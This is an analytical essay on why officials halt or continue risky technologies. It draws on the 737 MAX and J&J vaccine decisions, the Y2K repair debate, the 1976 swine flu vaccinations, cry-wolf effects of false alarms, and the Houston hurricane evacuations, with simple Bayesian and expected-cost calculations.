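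People may also act because others expect it. The encyclopedia entry *Action bias* notes that goalkeepers facing a penalty kick usually dive, though they would do better to stay in the middle of the goal. A goalkeeper who stands still while the ball goes into the corner looks as if he didn't try. A regulator who changes nothing after an accident may give the same impression, which fits the earlier finding that people regret inaction more when it follows a loss.

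COVID-19 lockdowns were a large test of whether the public punishes leaders for a costly halt. *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani, Blais and Loewen, 2021) compared people in Western Europe who were surveyed just before their country's lockdown with others surveyed just after it began. Lockdowns increased people's intention to vote for the party of the prime minister or president, their trust in government and their satisfaction with democracy. The comparison covers only the first weeks, when the danger was constantly in the news, so it is weak evidence about halts whose costs continue for longer or whose danger is hard to see.

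### What turns the asymmetry round

Regulators had a duty to protect the public in each of the three cases, so duty can't explain why they halted in some and not in others. Other circumstances did vary:

| Decision | If nobody decided | Victims the public could point to | What other countries had done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | No sales | None yet, but approval could create some | Varies | Wait for trials |
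| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, April 2021 | Vaccination continued | Six women with clots | Several had paused a similar vaccine | Halted |
| 737 MAX, December 2018 | Flights continued | 189 people, in a crash the FAA blamed largely on the pilots | Airlines still flying it | Continued |
| 737 MAX, 12 March 2019 | Flights continued | 346 people in two crashes | Ten authorities had grounded it | Continued until the next afternoon |

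The default matters most before anyone has been hurt, when an official has to sign an approval but needs no excuse to wait. Once a product is in use, the default only weakly protects the person who lets it continue, as the vaccine pause shows. Identifiable victims can outweigh that protection because they raise *b*, the blame for failing to halt. Public beliefs about the cause matter as much as the number of victims. Regulators paused a vaccine after six cases, but an aircraft kept flying after 189 deaths as long as officials thought the pilots were mostly at fault.

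When other countries halt, an official who also halts risks less blame for a false alarm (*a*), and one who continues risks more blame for a disaster (*b*). In the earlier invented example, where *a* was 20, *b* was 100 and there was no credit for a halt, the personal threshold was 16.7 percent. If other countries' halts cut *a* to 5 and raise *b* to 200, the threshold falls to 5 / 205, or 2.4 percent. Several European countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in mid-March 2021, which may have made the American pause easier to defend. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compares these pauses with continued use in other countries. The European pauses were also evidence of risk, since the clots looked alike and the two vaccines use related technology. Officials who follow other countries to protect themselves will therefore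 often halt at the same time as officials who have learned from them.

A duty to protect the public reduces omission bias in laboratory studies. Such a duty seems to help in real decisions to halt a technology, but not to be enough. The FAA had this duty in December 2018 and still let the Boeing 737 MAX fly. Boeing's managers, whose job was to build and sell aircraft, kept delivering it.

These cases are not evidence of how often regulators halt too quickly, just as Armero is not evidence of how often officials act too slowly. They do refute the general claim that leaders fear blame for action more than for inaction. But two of the circumstances that reverse this asymmetry are usually missing for the earliest and most useful halts, because victims and the example of other countries tend to appear only after the harm has started. Lawmakers can set the default and assign the duty beforehand,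 as they have for medicines, whereas an AI company can generally keep training a model until somebody decides to stop.

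## Why a precaution that works looks unnecessary: the Year 2000 computer problem

People can still learn something when no disaster follows a precaution, but how much they learn depends on how likely they think the precaution was to work.

Suppose a threat has a 30 percent chance of being real. If it is real and nobody acts, it is certain to cause a disaster, but a precaution would stop it nine times in ten. The authorities take the precaution and nothing happens. Either the threat was never real, which had a probability of 0.7, or it was real and the precaution stopped it, which had a probability of 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. Together these make 0.97, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the threat was real is now

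0.27 / 0.97 = 0.278

That is about 28 percent, only slightly less than the original 30. An observer who forgets the precaution assumes that a real threat would certainly have caused a disaster, and logically concludes that the threat was never real.

Someone who remembers the precaution but thinks it was nearly useless will come to almost the same conclusion:

| Chance that the precaution stops a real threat | Probability that the threat was real, after a quiet outcome |
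|---|---|
| 100 percent | 30 percent |
| 90 percent | 28 percent |
| 50 percent | 18 percent |
| 10 percent | 4 percent |
| 0 percent | 0 percent |

Two people who both started at 30 percent can therefore see the same quiet outcome and end up at 28 and 4 percent without either making a mistake. They disagree about how well the precaution works, and the quiet outcome is very little evidence about that.

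Places that took no precaution provide better evidence. Suppose ten similar countries did nothing, and a real threat would have struck each of them independently with a probability of 30 percent. All ten would escape a real threat only about 3 percent of the time, so if they do escape, the estimated probability that the threat was real falls from 28 percent to about 1 percent. But if other countries' precautions had protected the ten without anyone noticing, and each ran only a 5 percent risk, all ten would escape about 60 percent of the time, and the estimate would fall only to 19 percent. The comparison is weak evidence until someone has checked that the ten were really unprotected.

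Tests can also help show whether a precaution is needed, if engineers can briefly switch it off or expose a copy of the system to the danger. Partial failures can help too, because if a repair programme misses one fault in ten, the missed faults are a sample of what the other nine would have done. If their effects are trivial, the prevented failures may have been trivial too, although the sample is biased if the repairers fixed the worst faults first.

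People still disagree about the Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, even though all of this evidence is available for it. The repairs were a precaution rather than a halt, since most of the world's computers kept running, but the inference afterwards is the same.

### The missing century

In the 1960s computer storage was expensive, and data often came on punched cards with room for 80 characters. Programmers saved space by recording years with two digits. This works for calculating a person's age within one century, because 99 minus 50 gives the same result as 1999 minus 1950. But in 2000 a computer would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, explains that it was nearly impossible to predict what a given system would do with such a number. It might keep running, fill a database with errors or stop.

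In 1971 the computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" about two-digit years, but few people paid attention until the 1990s. By then there had been some comic early signs of the problem. In the lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017), a software engineer who had run Deloitte's international Y2K services, tells of a 104-year-old American who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

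Thomas describes several related faults. Some personal computers would reset their clocks to 1980. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the end of a file. Others knew that century years are not usually leap years but forgot that 2000 was an exception. Factories also relied on small industrial controllers with their own two-digit clocks, often without documentation.

Thomas worried that the same fault could make very many systems fail at once. Engineers usually guard against failure with a backup, but a backup of the same design would fail at the same moment.

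### What the repairs cost

Programmers could expand every date to four digits, which was thorough but slow. They could also use "windowing", which left the data unchanged and made the program read, say, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and all other two-digit years as 1900s dates. Windowing was cheaper but only postponed the problem. Many companies replaced their systems instead.

Governments and auditors put pressure on businesses. By 1997 most British audit firms had warned clients that they might not approve the accounts of a company whose essential systems could fail. President Clinton set up a Y2K council in February 1998, and Britain had two bodies urging businesses to prepare.

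People often put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion, but the top of that range looks too high. The main official review in the United States, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), cites $320 billion from the research firm IDC and $500 billion from a Newsweek journalist. Thomas gives $300 billion to $500 billion and admits that the range is "not well evidenced". Estimates for the United States alone run from $100 billion, by the Commerce Department, to as much as $225 billion, by the consultancy Gartner.

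The Commerce Department pointed out that some of this money would have gone to new computers anyway, so the extra cost was lower than the totals. But the totals may not include the harm the repairs did. Lamonts Apparel, which ran 38 department stores in the Pacific Northwest, filed for bankruptcy protection and blamed slow sales and the unexpected cost of Y2K work.

### Turning the clock forward

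Engineers could test for this danger by setting a computer's clock to 31 December 1999 and waiting for midnight. Few other threats can be tested so easily. *Y2K*, a forum post that presents the episode as a model for making advanced AI safe, notes that the test let people see what would happen to their own systems if they did nothing.

Thomas collected some of the results. When Chrysler turned forward the clocks at a Michigan assembly plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. When a Swedish nuclear utility did the same in 1998, its computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. One in ten Visa card machines couldn't handle cards that expired after 1999. BP's exploration arm told its consultants that one error found on its oil platforms had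 justified the whole programme.

These results refute the claim that the bug was a hoax. They don't show how many systems were in danger, because people repeat the dramatic results and forget the dull ones. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10 percent used dates. Of those, 4 percent had a fault, or about three controllers. Kraft still had to find them, because a production line with a faulty controller might undercook the food.

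Testing also reduced one of the biggest fears, that chips embedded in lifts, pipelines and power stations would fail. Nobody could repair these chips without replacing the equipment. The Senate committee reports that in late 1998 and early 1999 forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 put the rate at 0.001 percent. Much of this threat had never been real, and people learned this from tests before the date arrived, so they didn't have to argue afterwards about why so little had failed.

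### What failed anyway

The Senate committee counted hundreds of reported problems after 1 January 2000, most of them quickly fixed and none causing serious disruption. Eight hundred slot machines in Delaware shut down. A bank fault delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day. A boiler pump in the Russian Far East failed and left 8,900 people without heat. The committee warned that it could not verify every incident or be sure that Y2K had caused each one.

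The reports also conflict. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The committee lists no reactor shutdowns, only faults in non-safety systems at most plants and a Ukrainian plant that lost 45 percent of its output. The committee wrote within weeks of the date, so it may have missed some shutdowns, but Thomas's count needs better support than a list of reported problems.

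Repairs caused some of the failures. What Thomas calls a "mis-fix" left the Pentagon unable to process any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and with only a trickle of data from five satellites for days afterwards.

In the worst failure he describes, a computer system in nine British hospitals, which had worked perfectly for a decade, began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women in January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw an unusual number of babies with the condition.

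If these were the faults that repairers missed, most of the faults they caught were probably minor too. But repairers concentrated on banks, power companies and air traffic control, so the missed faults are better evidence about cash registers and parking meters than about the systems people feared for.

### Quiggin's comparison

The strongest case against the repairs comes from Quiggin (2005), an Australian economist who had predicted that little would happen. In *The Y2K scare*, he argued that most of the money was wasted and that "fix on failure", mending each fault when it showed up, would have been enough for nearly everything.

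Quiggin's main evidence is the countries that did little to prepare for Y2K. *Mini Y2K on the way* (Quiggin, 2005) called those that did almost nothing "clear evidence" that people had overstated the risk. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British Y2K body advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some countries. By the time midnight reached New York, Europe was evidently fine. Small businesses and schools that had ignored the problem reopened in January with few difficulties.

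The computer scientist Ross Anderson had noticed the same contrast beforehand. British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions of pounds, while similar companies in Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, were doing nothing. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) concluded that the two groups could not both be right. He also reported on an audit of the 150 or so departments and colleges of Cambridge University, which ran hospital clinics, particle accelerators and what amounted almost to a hotel chain. None of the bugs found would have done serious harm if the university had ignored them until January. This evidence is useful because he published it three weeks before the date, so the outcome couldn't have influenced him. But suppliers had already provided patches for the university's most expensive equipment, such as its scanners, so some of the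 repair work had been done before the audit.

Quiggin also based an argument on Gartner's prediction that 35 percent of failures would come during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000. No critical system failed in 1999, so he thought the best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures. This is a good argument against anyone who expected hundreds of them. It is weaker against someone who expected three, because only about one of those would have fallen in 1999, and there was roughly a 35 percent chance of seeing none that year.

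Another of his arguments has a counterexample. He reasoned that computers must have been getting dates wrong in every leap year since the 1960s, and that nobody had heard of any serious consequences. But on 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, an aluminium plant's control system subtracted 366 from 366, got a zero it couldn't handle, and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about it in time to override their system by hand. Thomas took the story from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the United Nations and World Bank backed.

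### How unprepared the unprepared were

The comparison with Italy works only if Italy was really unprotected and as exposed as other countries. The Senate committee admitted that the lack of major problems abroad was "somewhat surprising" and gave several possible reasons for it.

Other countries may have depended less on computers than the United States, which had about a quarter of the world's total and more tightly connected systems. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that, by the usual account of the problem, countries with older machines should have suffered more. That is a fair reply, but a country with more old machines and fewer machines overall could have had either more trouble or less.

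Italy also did more than its reputation suggests. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) compared spending in 1999 with the number of telephone lines, as a rough measure of how many digital systems a country had. Thomas reprints the figures:

| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
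| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Italy's spending, at half the American rate, was still substantial. But the table covers only one year, and IDC put total American spending at $134 billion. If Italy spent hardly anything before 1999, the ratio over the whole period was closer to eight to one.

Late starters also paid less for the same protection. In 1996, repairing a line of business software cost one or two dollars. By the end, automated tools had cut that to a few pennies, and the big suppliers had corrected products they sold worldwide. Multinational companies had fixed their own plants abroad and pressed local utilities to do the same. Quiggin replies that this contradicts the claim that every device needed individual checking, and asks why Australia didn't wait as Italy did. That is a good question about Australia but not about the world as a whole, because if every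 country had waited, the cheap tools and corrected software would have come much later.

The committee's other explanations partly support Quiggin's argument. It says that some countries started so late that they could only plan for trouble, so they put extra staff on standby and switched to manual operation. Many turned their computers' clocks back. These measures worked, and they are very close to a "fix on failure" approach.

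Problems abroad may also have gone unreported. The committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the international centre although reliable news services had reported some. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that people overseas had been embarrassed, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Countries could have hidden many wrong invoices out of embarrassment, but not a national power cut. The committee's list includes reports of power, customs, tax and treasury failures in the Gambia, and of faults at more than 15 percent of small businesses in France, though those businesses seem to have coped.

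By Quiggin's own account, Italy repaired only its critical systems, which is the approach he recommends. He would vigorously repair the few systems that must never stop and fix the others only when they failed. Italy's experience is therefore good evidence that a smaller, better-targeted effort would have been enough, but it does little to show that nothing needed fixing.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the danger, and that some forced customers into needless upgrades. In the comments on his essay *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin accepts that the repairs were important and successful for programmers in large organisations. He objects to offices having to check whether their microwave ovens were compliant. The two still disagree about systems between these extremes, such as company accounts and hospital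 laboratories.

Fix on failure is a good policy for those systems only when people can see the failure. A shop notices at once if its till rejects every card, but the nine hospitals didn't notice that their test results were wrong. A reader who replied to Quiggin had worked on laboratory software in Queensland and said his team had found faults that would have affected pathology services for millions of patients. Nobody has checked his account, but the British case makes it believable.

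The total spending looks harder to justify. In July 1998 Anderson told colleagues that there was perhaps a 5 percent chance of serious disruption across Britain, such as a power failure lasting more than two days. If the same figure held for the United States and the repairs were sure to work, spending $100 billion would have been worthwhile only if serious disruption would have cost more than $2,000 billion, about a fifth of annual US output. A few days without electricity would have cost far less. Anderson thought milder disruption was more likely, and the money also bought new equipment, so the case for the spending was stronger than this calculation implies. Even so, it suggests that the first billions were well spent and that many of the later ones were not.

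The Senate committee concluded more generously that the effort was justified and the spending necessary. It relied on what people knew in 1998 and early 1999, which is the right standard for judging a decision. But it had spent two years urging organisations to prepare, and it did not compare costs and benefits. Australia's final report, on a programme that officially cost A$12 billion, was 17 pages long and had no such comparison either.

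### Who stood to be blamed

Expected blame also pushed people toward caution over Y2K. Quiggin describes how, inside an organisation, a manager who argued for fix on failure would get little credit for saving money and a great deal of blame if something broke. Managers who argued for checking everything ran almost no risk, because if nothing went wrong, they could credit the checks. In the personal threshold, *a* was close to zero and *b* was large, so even a very small danger made preparation the safer choice.

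The preparedness paradox therefore did little harm to the officials who prepared, and nobody sued them for overspending.

Quiggin thinks lawsuits made this worse and explain why English-speaking countries, where people more often sue for damages, reacted most strongly. Congress was worried enough about such lawsuits to pass a law in 1999 to discourage frivolous Y2K claims. But lawsuits are a shaky explanation for the difference between countries. The Senate committee mentions that some analysts thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States, and neither has that legal tradition.

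Warning of the problem had been the risky choice in 1986, when Anderson worked at a British bank that was installing new accounting software. His boss pointed out that the software used two-digit years and would start to fail in 1999. Senior managers replied angrily that the board had approved the strategy and would tolerate no opposition. The boss resigned the following February, and the bank eventually spent a fortune on the fault he had described. Raising the alarm in 1986 meant challenging the board over something thirteen years off. By 1998 everyone had heard of the problem, and a manager who stayed quiet would have to explain why.

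Some agencies protected themselves in other ways. Britain's Medical Devices Agency refused to run a clearing house for information on which hospital equipment was safe, saying it would be irresponsible to spread claims it couldn't verify. Anderson called this a shocking evasion of responsibility. By publishing nothing, the agency avoided being wrong about any particular machine, but it left each hospital to find out for itself which equipment was safe.

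### How people remember it

By 6 January 2000, some people were already saying that the bug had never existed and that consultants had invented it. Rankin (2000) answered them that day in *Rankin On Thursday*, a New Zealand newspaper column. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, recalls that Australian climate sceptics who had gone along with the preparations in 1999 began citing Y2K as a false alarm within weeks of the date change. Thomas thinks people who use Y2K to dismiss expert warnings have drawn completely the wrong conclusion, and The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* makes a similar complaint.

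Hardly anyone has changed sides. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that people who supported the repairs take the lack of disruption as evidence that the money worked, while sceptics see a hugely expensive mistake. This is what we would expect from the table at the start of this section, since the lack of disruption fits the beliefs of both someone who thinks the repairs were 90 percent effective and someone who thinks they were 10 percent effective. Whether people pay less attention to the next warning is a separate question.

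A programmer who replied to Quiggin's later essay complained that the press will criticize people for wasting money if they prepare and nothing happens, and for lacking foresight if they don't prepare and something does. Quiggin agreed. The complaint is a bit too gloomy, since the Senate committee's report publicly celebrated people who had prepared, though few people read Senate reports.

Loeb wants people to take Y2K seriously again instead of remembering it with a shrug or a laugh, and considers it a challenge that people "successfully met". He treats this as settled and doesn't address Quiggin's comparison, but his main lesson is about dependence on technology and doesn't rest on that claim. Y2K grew out of dull technical standards that people had adopted to save money, and by the 1990s even people who never touched a computer relied on systems that followed them. Loeb thinks AI is entering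 banking, telecommunications and energy in the same way, and that talk of the end of the world distracts from this. He doesn't discuss whether anyone should halt AI.

Y2K gives mixed support even to that lesson. It showed how much depended on computers but, as Thomas acknowledges, the quiet rollover also showed that systems were less tightly linked than people had feared and that failures did not cascade.

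### A society that prepares for nothing

Countries that did little about Y2K could be compared in January 2000 with those that did more. No such comparison is possible when a danger can destroy everyone who ignores it. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), a short online essay, describes two imaginary civilisations that face asteroids. One builds telescopes and deflects any asteroid that approaches, while the other does nothing. If no asteroid arrives, the second civilisation concludes that it was right to do nothing, but if one does arrive, nobody there survives to learn that this was a mistake.

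Suppose, using the numbers from the beginning of this section, that a hundred separate societies each face a threat that has a 30 percent chance of being real and, if real, is certain to destroy any society that ignores it. If all of them ignore it, about 70 survive. Those 70 are correct that the threat wasn't real in their case, and each will think its decision was sound. But the same decision destroyed the other 30, and the precaution would have saved 27 of them.

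Recurring dangers are even more misleading. Suppose that ignoring a danger brings a 10 percent chance of destruction every century. Of a thousand societies that ignore it, about 590 are left after five centuries. The danger has never destroyed any of these 590, yet each still faces a 10 percent chance of destruction in the next century. Survival is some evidence that the danger is small, since a safe society is more likely to last that long, but philosophers disagree about how much survivors can rely on this evidence when they could not have observed their own destruction.

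The civilisation with telescopes has better evidence because it has seen the asteroids it deflected, and critics who think the programme is a waste can check the tracking data. The civilisation without telescopes has seen no asteroids and suffered no impacts, and will probably take both facts as proof that it was right.

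## What people do after an alarm that came to nothing

Governments regularly prepare for threats that turn out to be harmless, and many officials fear that each false alarm makes people ignore the next warning. If they are right, a needless precaution wastes money and also weakens the response to later threats. The public might stop complying, or officials might stop giving orders for fear of looking foolish again.

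### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In January 1976 some recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a kind of flu virus that normally infects pigs, and one of them died. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and that people under 50 had no immunity to it. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, used files and interviews to reconstruct the government's response, at the request of Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977.

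By March, investigators had found 13 sick men and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but no spread between people anywhere else in the world. Advisers to the Center for Disease Control (CDC) still agreed that manufacturers should start making a vaccine, because it takes months to grow in eggs. Most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but none argued for a number at the meeting.

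Officials described the danger in stronger terms as the news moved up the government. The CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote in a memo of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Two days after finishing it, he met the health secretary, David Mathews, who told the budget director later that morning that the virus would kill a million Americans. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that some advisers may have been thinking of a 2 percent chance that the virus would spread and a separate 2 percent chance that it would be as severe as in 1918, which together make 1 in 2,500. Even at those odds, a potential toll of a million means 400 expected deaths. Congress provided $135 million, or about $340,000 for each of those lives, if the vaccine worked perfectly and reached everyone. It would have done neither, but the programme was not absurd.

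Officials also thought about blame. One CDC staff member remembered a "no-win situation", in which people would be furious if a pandemic came and they couldn't get vaccinated, and would accuse the agency of crying wolf if no pandemic came. A colleague asked Sencer to imagine the public learning that the government had made a vaccine and left it in the refrigerator while people died. Sencer advised in his memo that an administration could tolerate unnecessary health spending better than unnecessary deaths. In terms of the personal threshold, he expected *b* to be much larger than *a*.

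One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. He wanted a condition, set in advance, that would trigger a halt, but nobody gave him one. In July, President Ford asked whether anything had changed, and his senior health official replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists by then sensed that the odds were falling every week, but an official assessment that gave no probability could not reflect the decline.

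Vaccination began on 1 October, after insurers had refused to cover the manufacturers and Congress had passed a law to deal with the liability. More than 40 million civilians were vaccinated. Swine flu never came, apart from one case in Missouri that investigators could not trace directly to pigs. In late November, doctors in Minnesota began reporting vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and sometimes death. A quick survey of neurologists in eleven states suggested that the vaccine increased the risk. Some experts doubted the statistics, but officials couldn't ask people to consent to a risk that nobody had measured, so they suspended the programme on 16 December.

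The vaccine can't plausibly explain why the epidemic never came, in the way that people say computer repairs explain the quiet start to the year 2000. About four in five Americans were never vaccinated, and the virus didn't spread among them or abroad.

Califano replaced Sencer as CDC director soon after taking office in 1977. Sencer had expected a needless precaution to be the safer mistake, and he lost his post after making it. (A new administration replaces some senior officials anyway, and the side effect made this false alarm much worse than a waste of money.)

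It is less clear whether the episode made the next precaution harder. In October, three elderly people in Pittsburgh had died shortly after vaccination at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. Polls showed fewer people intending to be vaccinated afterwards. Yet 2.4 million people had the vaccine that week, and 6.4 million did in a single week a month later, as more states started. In late January 1977, A/Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home, and the only vaccine against it was a mixture that included the swine flu vaccine. Califano, the new secretary, released it, so the same product was back in use within two months despite the public label of "fiasco".

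Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was probably small, though they admitted that nobody had good information. A summary of their study, however, mentions a progressive loss of credibility for health authorities. Neustadt and Fineberg found the strongest reaction among officials and scientific advisers, whose voices still cracked when they talked about it more than a year later. A survey of the public would not show whether these people hesitate at the next alarm.

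### The review of the 2009 pandemic

On 11 June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 virus (swine flu). It proved milder than many had feared, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating. In a BMJ investigation, *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, Cohen and Carter (2010) questioned WHO advisers' ties to drug companies. Intellectual Property Watch (2010) reported that rich countries were disposing of surplus vaccine while poorer ones still didn't have enough.

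This wasn't a false alarm in the sense of 1976, because the virus did spread around the world. The dispute was about severity.

WHO's director-general asked outside experts to review the response, and Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the 1978 study, chaired the committee. Its preview report rejected the charge that WHO had overstated the threat, according to CIDRAP News' *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* (2011). Intellectual Property Watch's *Draft Review Finds No WHO Malfeasance On Pandemics* (2011) reports that the committee also found the world unprepared for another pandemic. But the committee called the agency's definition of a pandemic and its phases "needlessly complex" and criticised it for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret, Cheng (2011) reported in *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed*.

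The secrecy mattered because people wonder about motives when a precaution looks needless. If WHO had published its advisers' names and interests from the start, it could have answered the accusation of undue influence much sooner. The review cleared the organisation, but only after nearly a year of suspicion, which a future director-general will presumably remember when deciding whether to declare a pandemic.

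### Tornado warnings and hurricane evacuations

Weather forecasters issue enough warnings for researchers to measure the effects of false alarms. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado follows in the warned area.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with higher and lower false-alarm ratios, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They controlled for other features of the storm and the place, and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where recent warnings had more often been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries, depending on how they defined the area and period. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms,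 giving shorter notice*, Simmons defended forecasters who had begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. They were missing more tornadoes as a result, but he saw merit in fewer false alarms.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that false alarms did not make people less likely to respond to weather warnings. It drew on four surveys of residents of the southeastern states, with 4,162 respondents in all. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a respondent's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether people took shelter. Respondents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their guesses about false alarms did not correlate with the local figures. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, but so were people who thought warnings were accurate. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely have stronger opinions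 about both.

The studies measured different things. Deaths are a matter of record, whereas people may tell a researcher they are more careful than they are. But the link between false alarms and deaths could have another cause. If storms in some areas are difficult to track, forecasters there will issue more false alarms and may also give worse warnings of real tornadoes. A regression can adjust only for recorded differences. It is also hard to see how people could react to a false-alarm ratio they don't know, although they might get used to ignoring sirens without noticing. People also disagree about what a false alarm is. If a tornado touches down ten miles away, a resident may count the warning as false while the forecaster counts it as correct.

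Hurricanes give people more time and information than tornadoes do. In 1996, South Carolina evacuated its coast for Hurricane Bertha and again, less than two months later, for Hurricane Fran. Both came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found that the needless first evacuation had little to do with whether people left for the second storm. Residents could see on television what Bertha had done to the next state, so they had reason to think they had been lucky rather than badly advised. People who get a tornado warning and then an ordinary thunderstorm have no such evidence.

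Judging by the evidence as a whole, frequent false alarms probably make people less likely to heed later warnings, but nobody has established how large this cry-wolf effect is.

Its size matters less to a decision about a halt than people tend to assume. Suppose that a false alarm causes a further loss D, because later halts become less effective. That loss comes only if no disaster was coming, so the expected cost of halting is C + (1 − p) × D + p × (1 − e) × L. Setting this below p × L, the expected cost of continuing, and collecting the terms in p gives a new halt threshold:

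p > (C + D) / (e × L + D)

In the earlier invented example, C was 10, L was 1,000 and e was 0.5, so the threshold was 2 percent. Suppose a false alarm cuts the effectiveness of the next halt from 0.5 to 0.45. If a disaster were certain next time, D would be 50 and the threshold would rise to 60 / 550, or 10.9 percent. But if the next halt is also a response to a 4 percent danger, D is only 2 and the threshold is 12 / 502, or 2.4 percent. If the distrust lasted for ten such halts, the threshold would be 5.8 percent. The risk of losing trust through a false alarm is therefore a good reason to hold back when real disasters are common, as with tornadoes, or when distrust lasts a long time, but a weak one when most warnings would have been false anyway.

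### Escapes by luck

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. It differs from a false alarm, after which people have taken an unnecessary precaution. People who come through a near miss have often gone without a precaution they needed, and they may learn to do so again.

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave participants data about the chance of failure and told only some of them about earlier near misses. Those who were told chose the riskier option more often. The risk felt smaller to them, though they hadn't necessarily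 concluded that failure was less probable.

Feeling safer is sometimes reasonable. Suppose you think it equally likely that a storm has a 5 percent or a 40 percent chance of wrecking your house, an average of 22.5 percent. If the house survives three storms, by Bayes' rule the probability that the lower figure is right rises to about 80 percent, and your estimate for the next storm should fall to 12 percent. But if you already know that the chance is 22.5 percent each time, surviving three storms shouldn't change your estimate for the fourth. Participants who had the failure data were closer to this second case, though they could reasonably have doubted whether the data applied to their own mission.

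A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested decisions about hazards such as a hurricane approaching a house and a storm threatening an oil rig. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that didn't happen took fewer precautions. When the description made it clear that disaster had almost happened, people took more precautions.

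An organisation can learn from a lucky escape if someone records how close it came to disaster and tells the people making the next decision. But officials will be tempted to describe every false alarm as a near miss, and the experiments suggest that this would influence people whether or not it was true.

### Houston in 2005 and 2017

In September 2005, three weeks after Hurricane Katrina, about 3 million people fled the Houston area as Hurricane Rita approached. Some sat in traffic for 20 hours in the heat. Rita came ashore near the Louisiana border, and Houston escaped the worst of it. The Texas Tribune (2017) reported that 73 of the 139 deaths the state linked to Rita came before the storm reached Texas. Twenty-three people died in a bus fire and ten of hyperthermia. Estimates of the deaths caused by the evacuation range from at least 60 in *Why was Houston not evacuated before Hurricane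 Harvey?* to as many as 107 in one mentioned by Pulse.

As Hurricane Harvey approached in August 2017, forecasters predicted extreme rain. Governor Greg Abbott urged people in low-lying areas to consider leaving even without a local order, while Houston's officials told residents to stay off the roads (Los Angeles Times, 2017). Severe flooding followed, and critics asked why nobody had ordered an evacuation.

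The officials gave several reasons:

- The mayor, Sylvester Turner, argued that putting millions of people on the road was more dangerous than the storm, and others cited Rita by name.
- Turner noted that the city wasn't in Harvey's direct path, according to Claims Journal's *Experts Refuse to Second-Guess Decision Not to Evacuate Houston* (2017).
- Ed Emmett, the county's chief executive, said that officials tell people to flee a storm surge but not rain.
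- An evacuation order before the storm would have met with ridicule. People would have "laughed at us or ignored it", in a remark quoted by The Federalist (2017).

Only the remark about ridicule shows a fear of crying wolf. Most of the other remarks are about what an evacuation does to the people who leave, which belongs in C. Turner spoke after the flooding had begun, when he had a decision to defend. But Emmett had already given his reason about rain on the Friday, and local officials had been citing Rita for days before that, so these weren't excuses made up afterwards.

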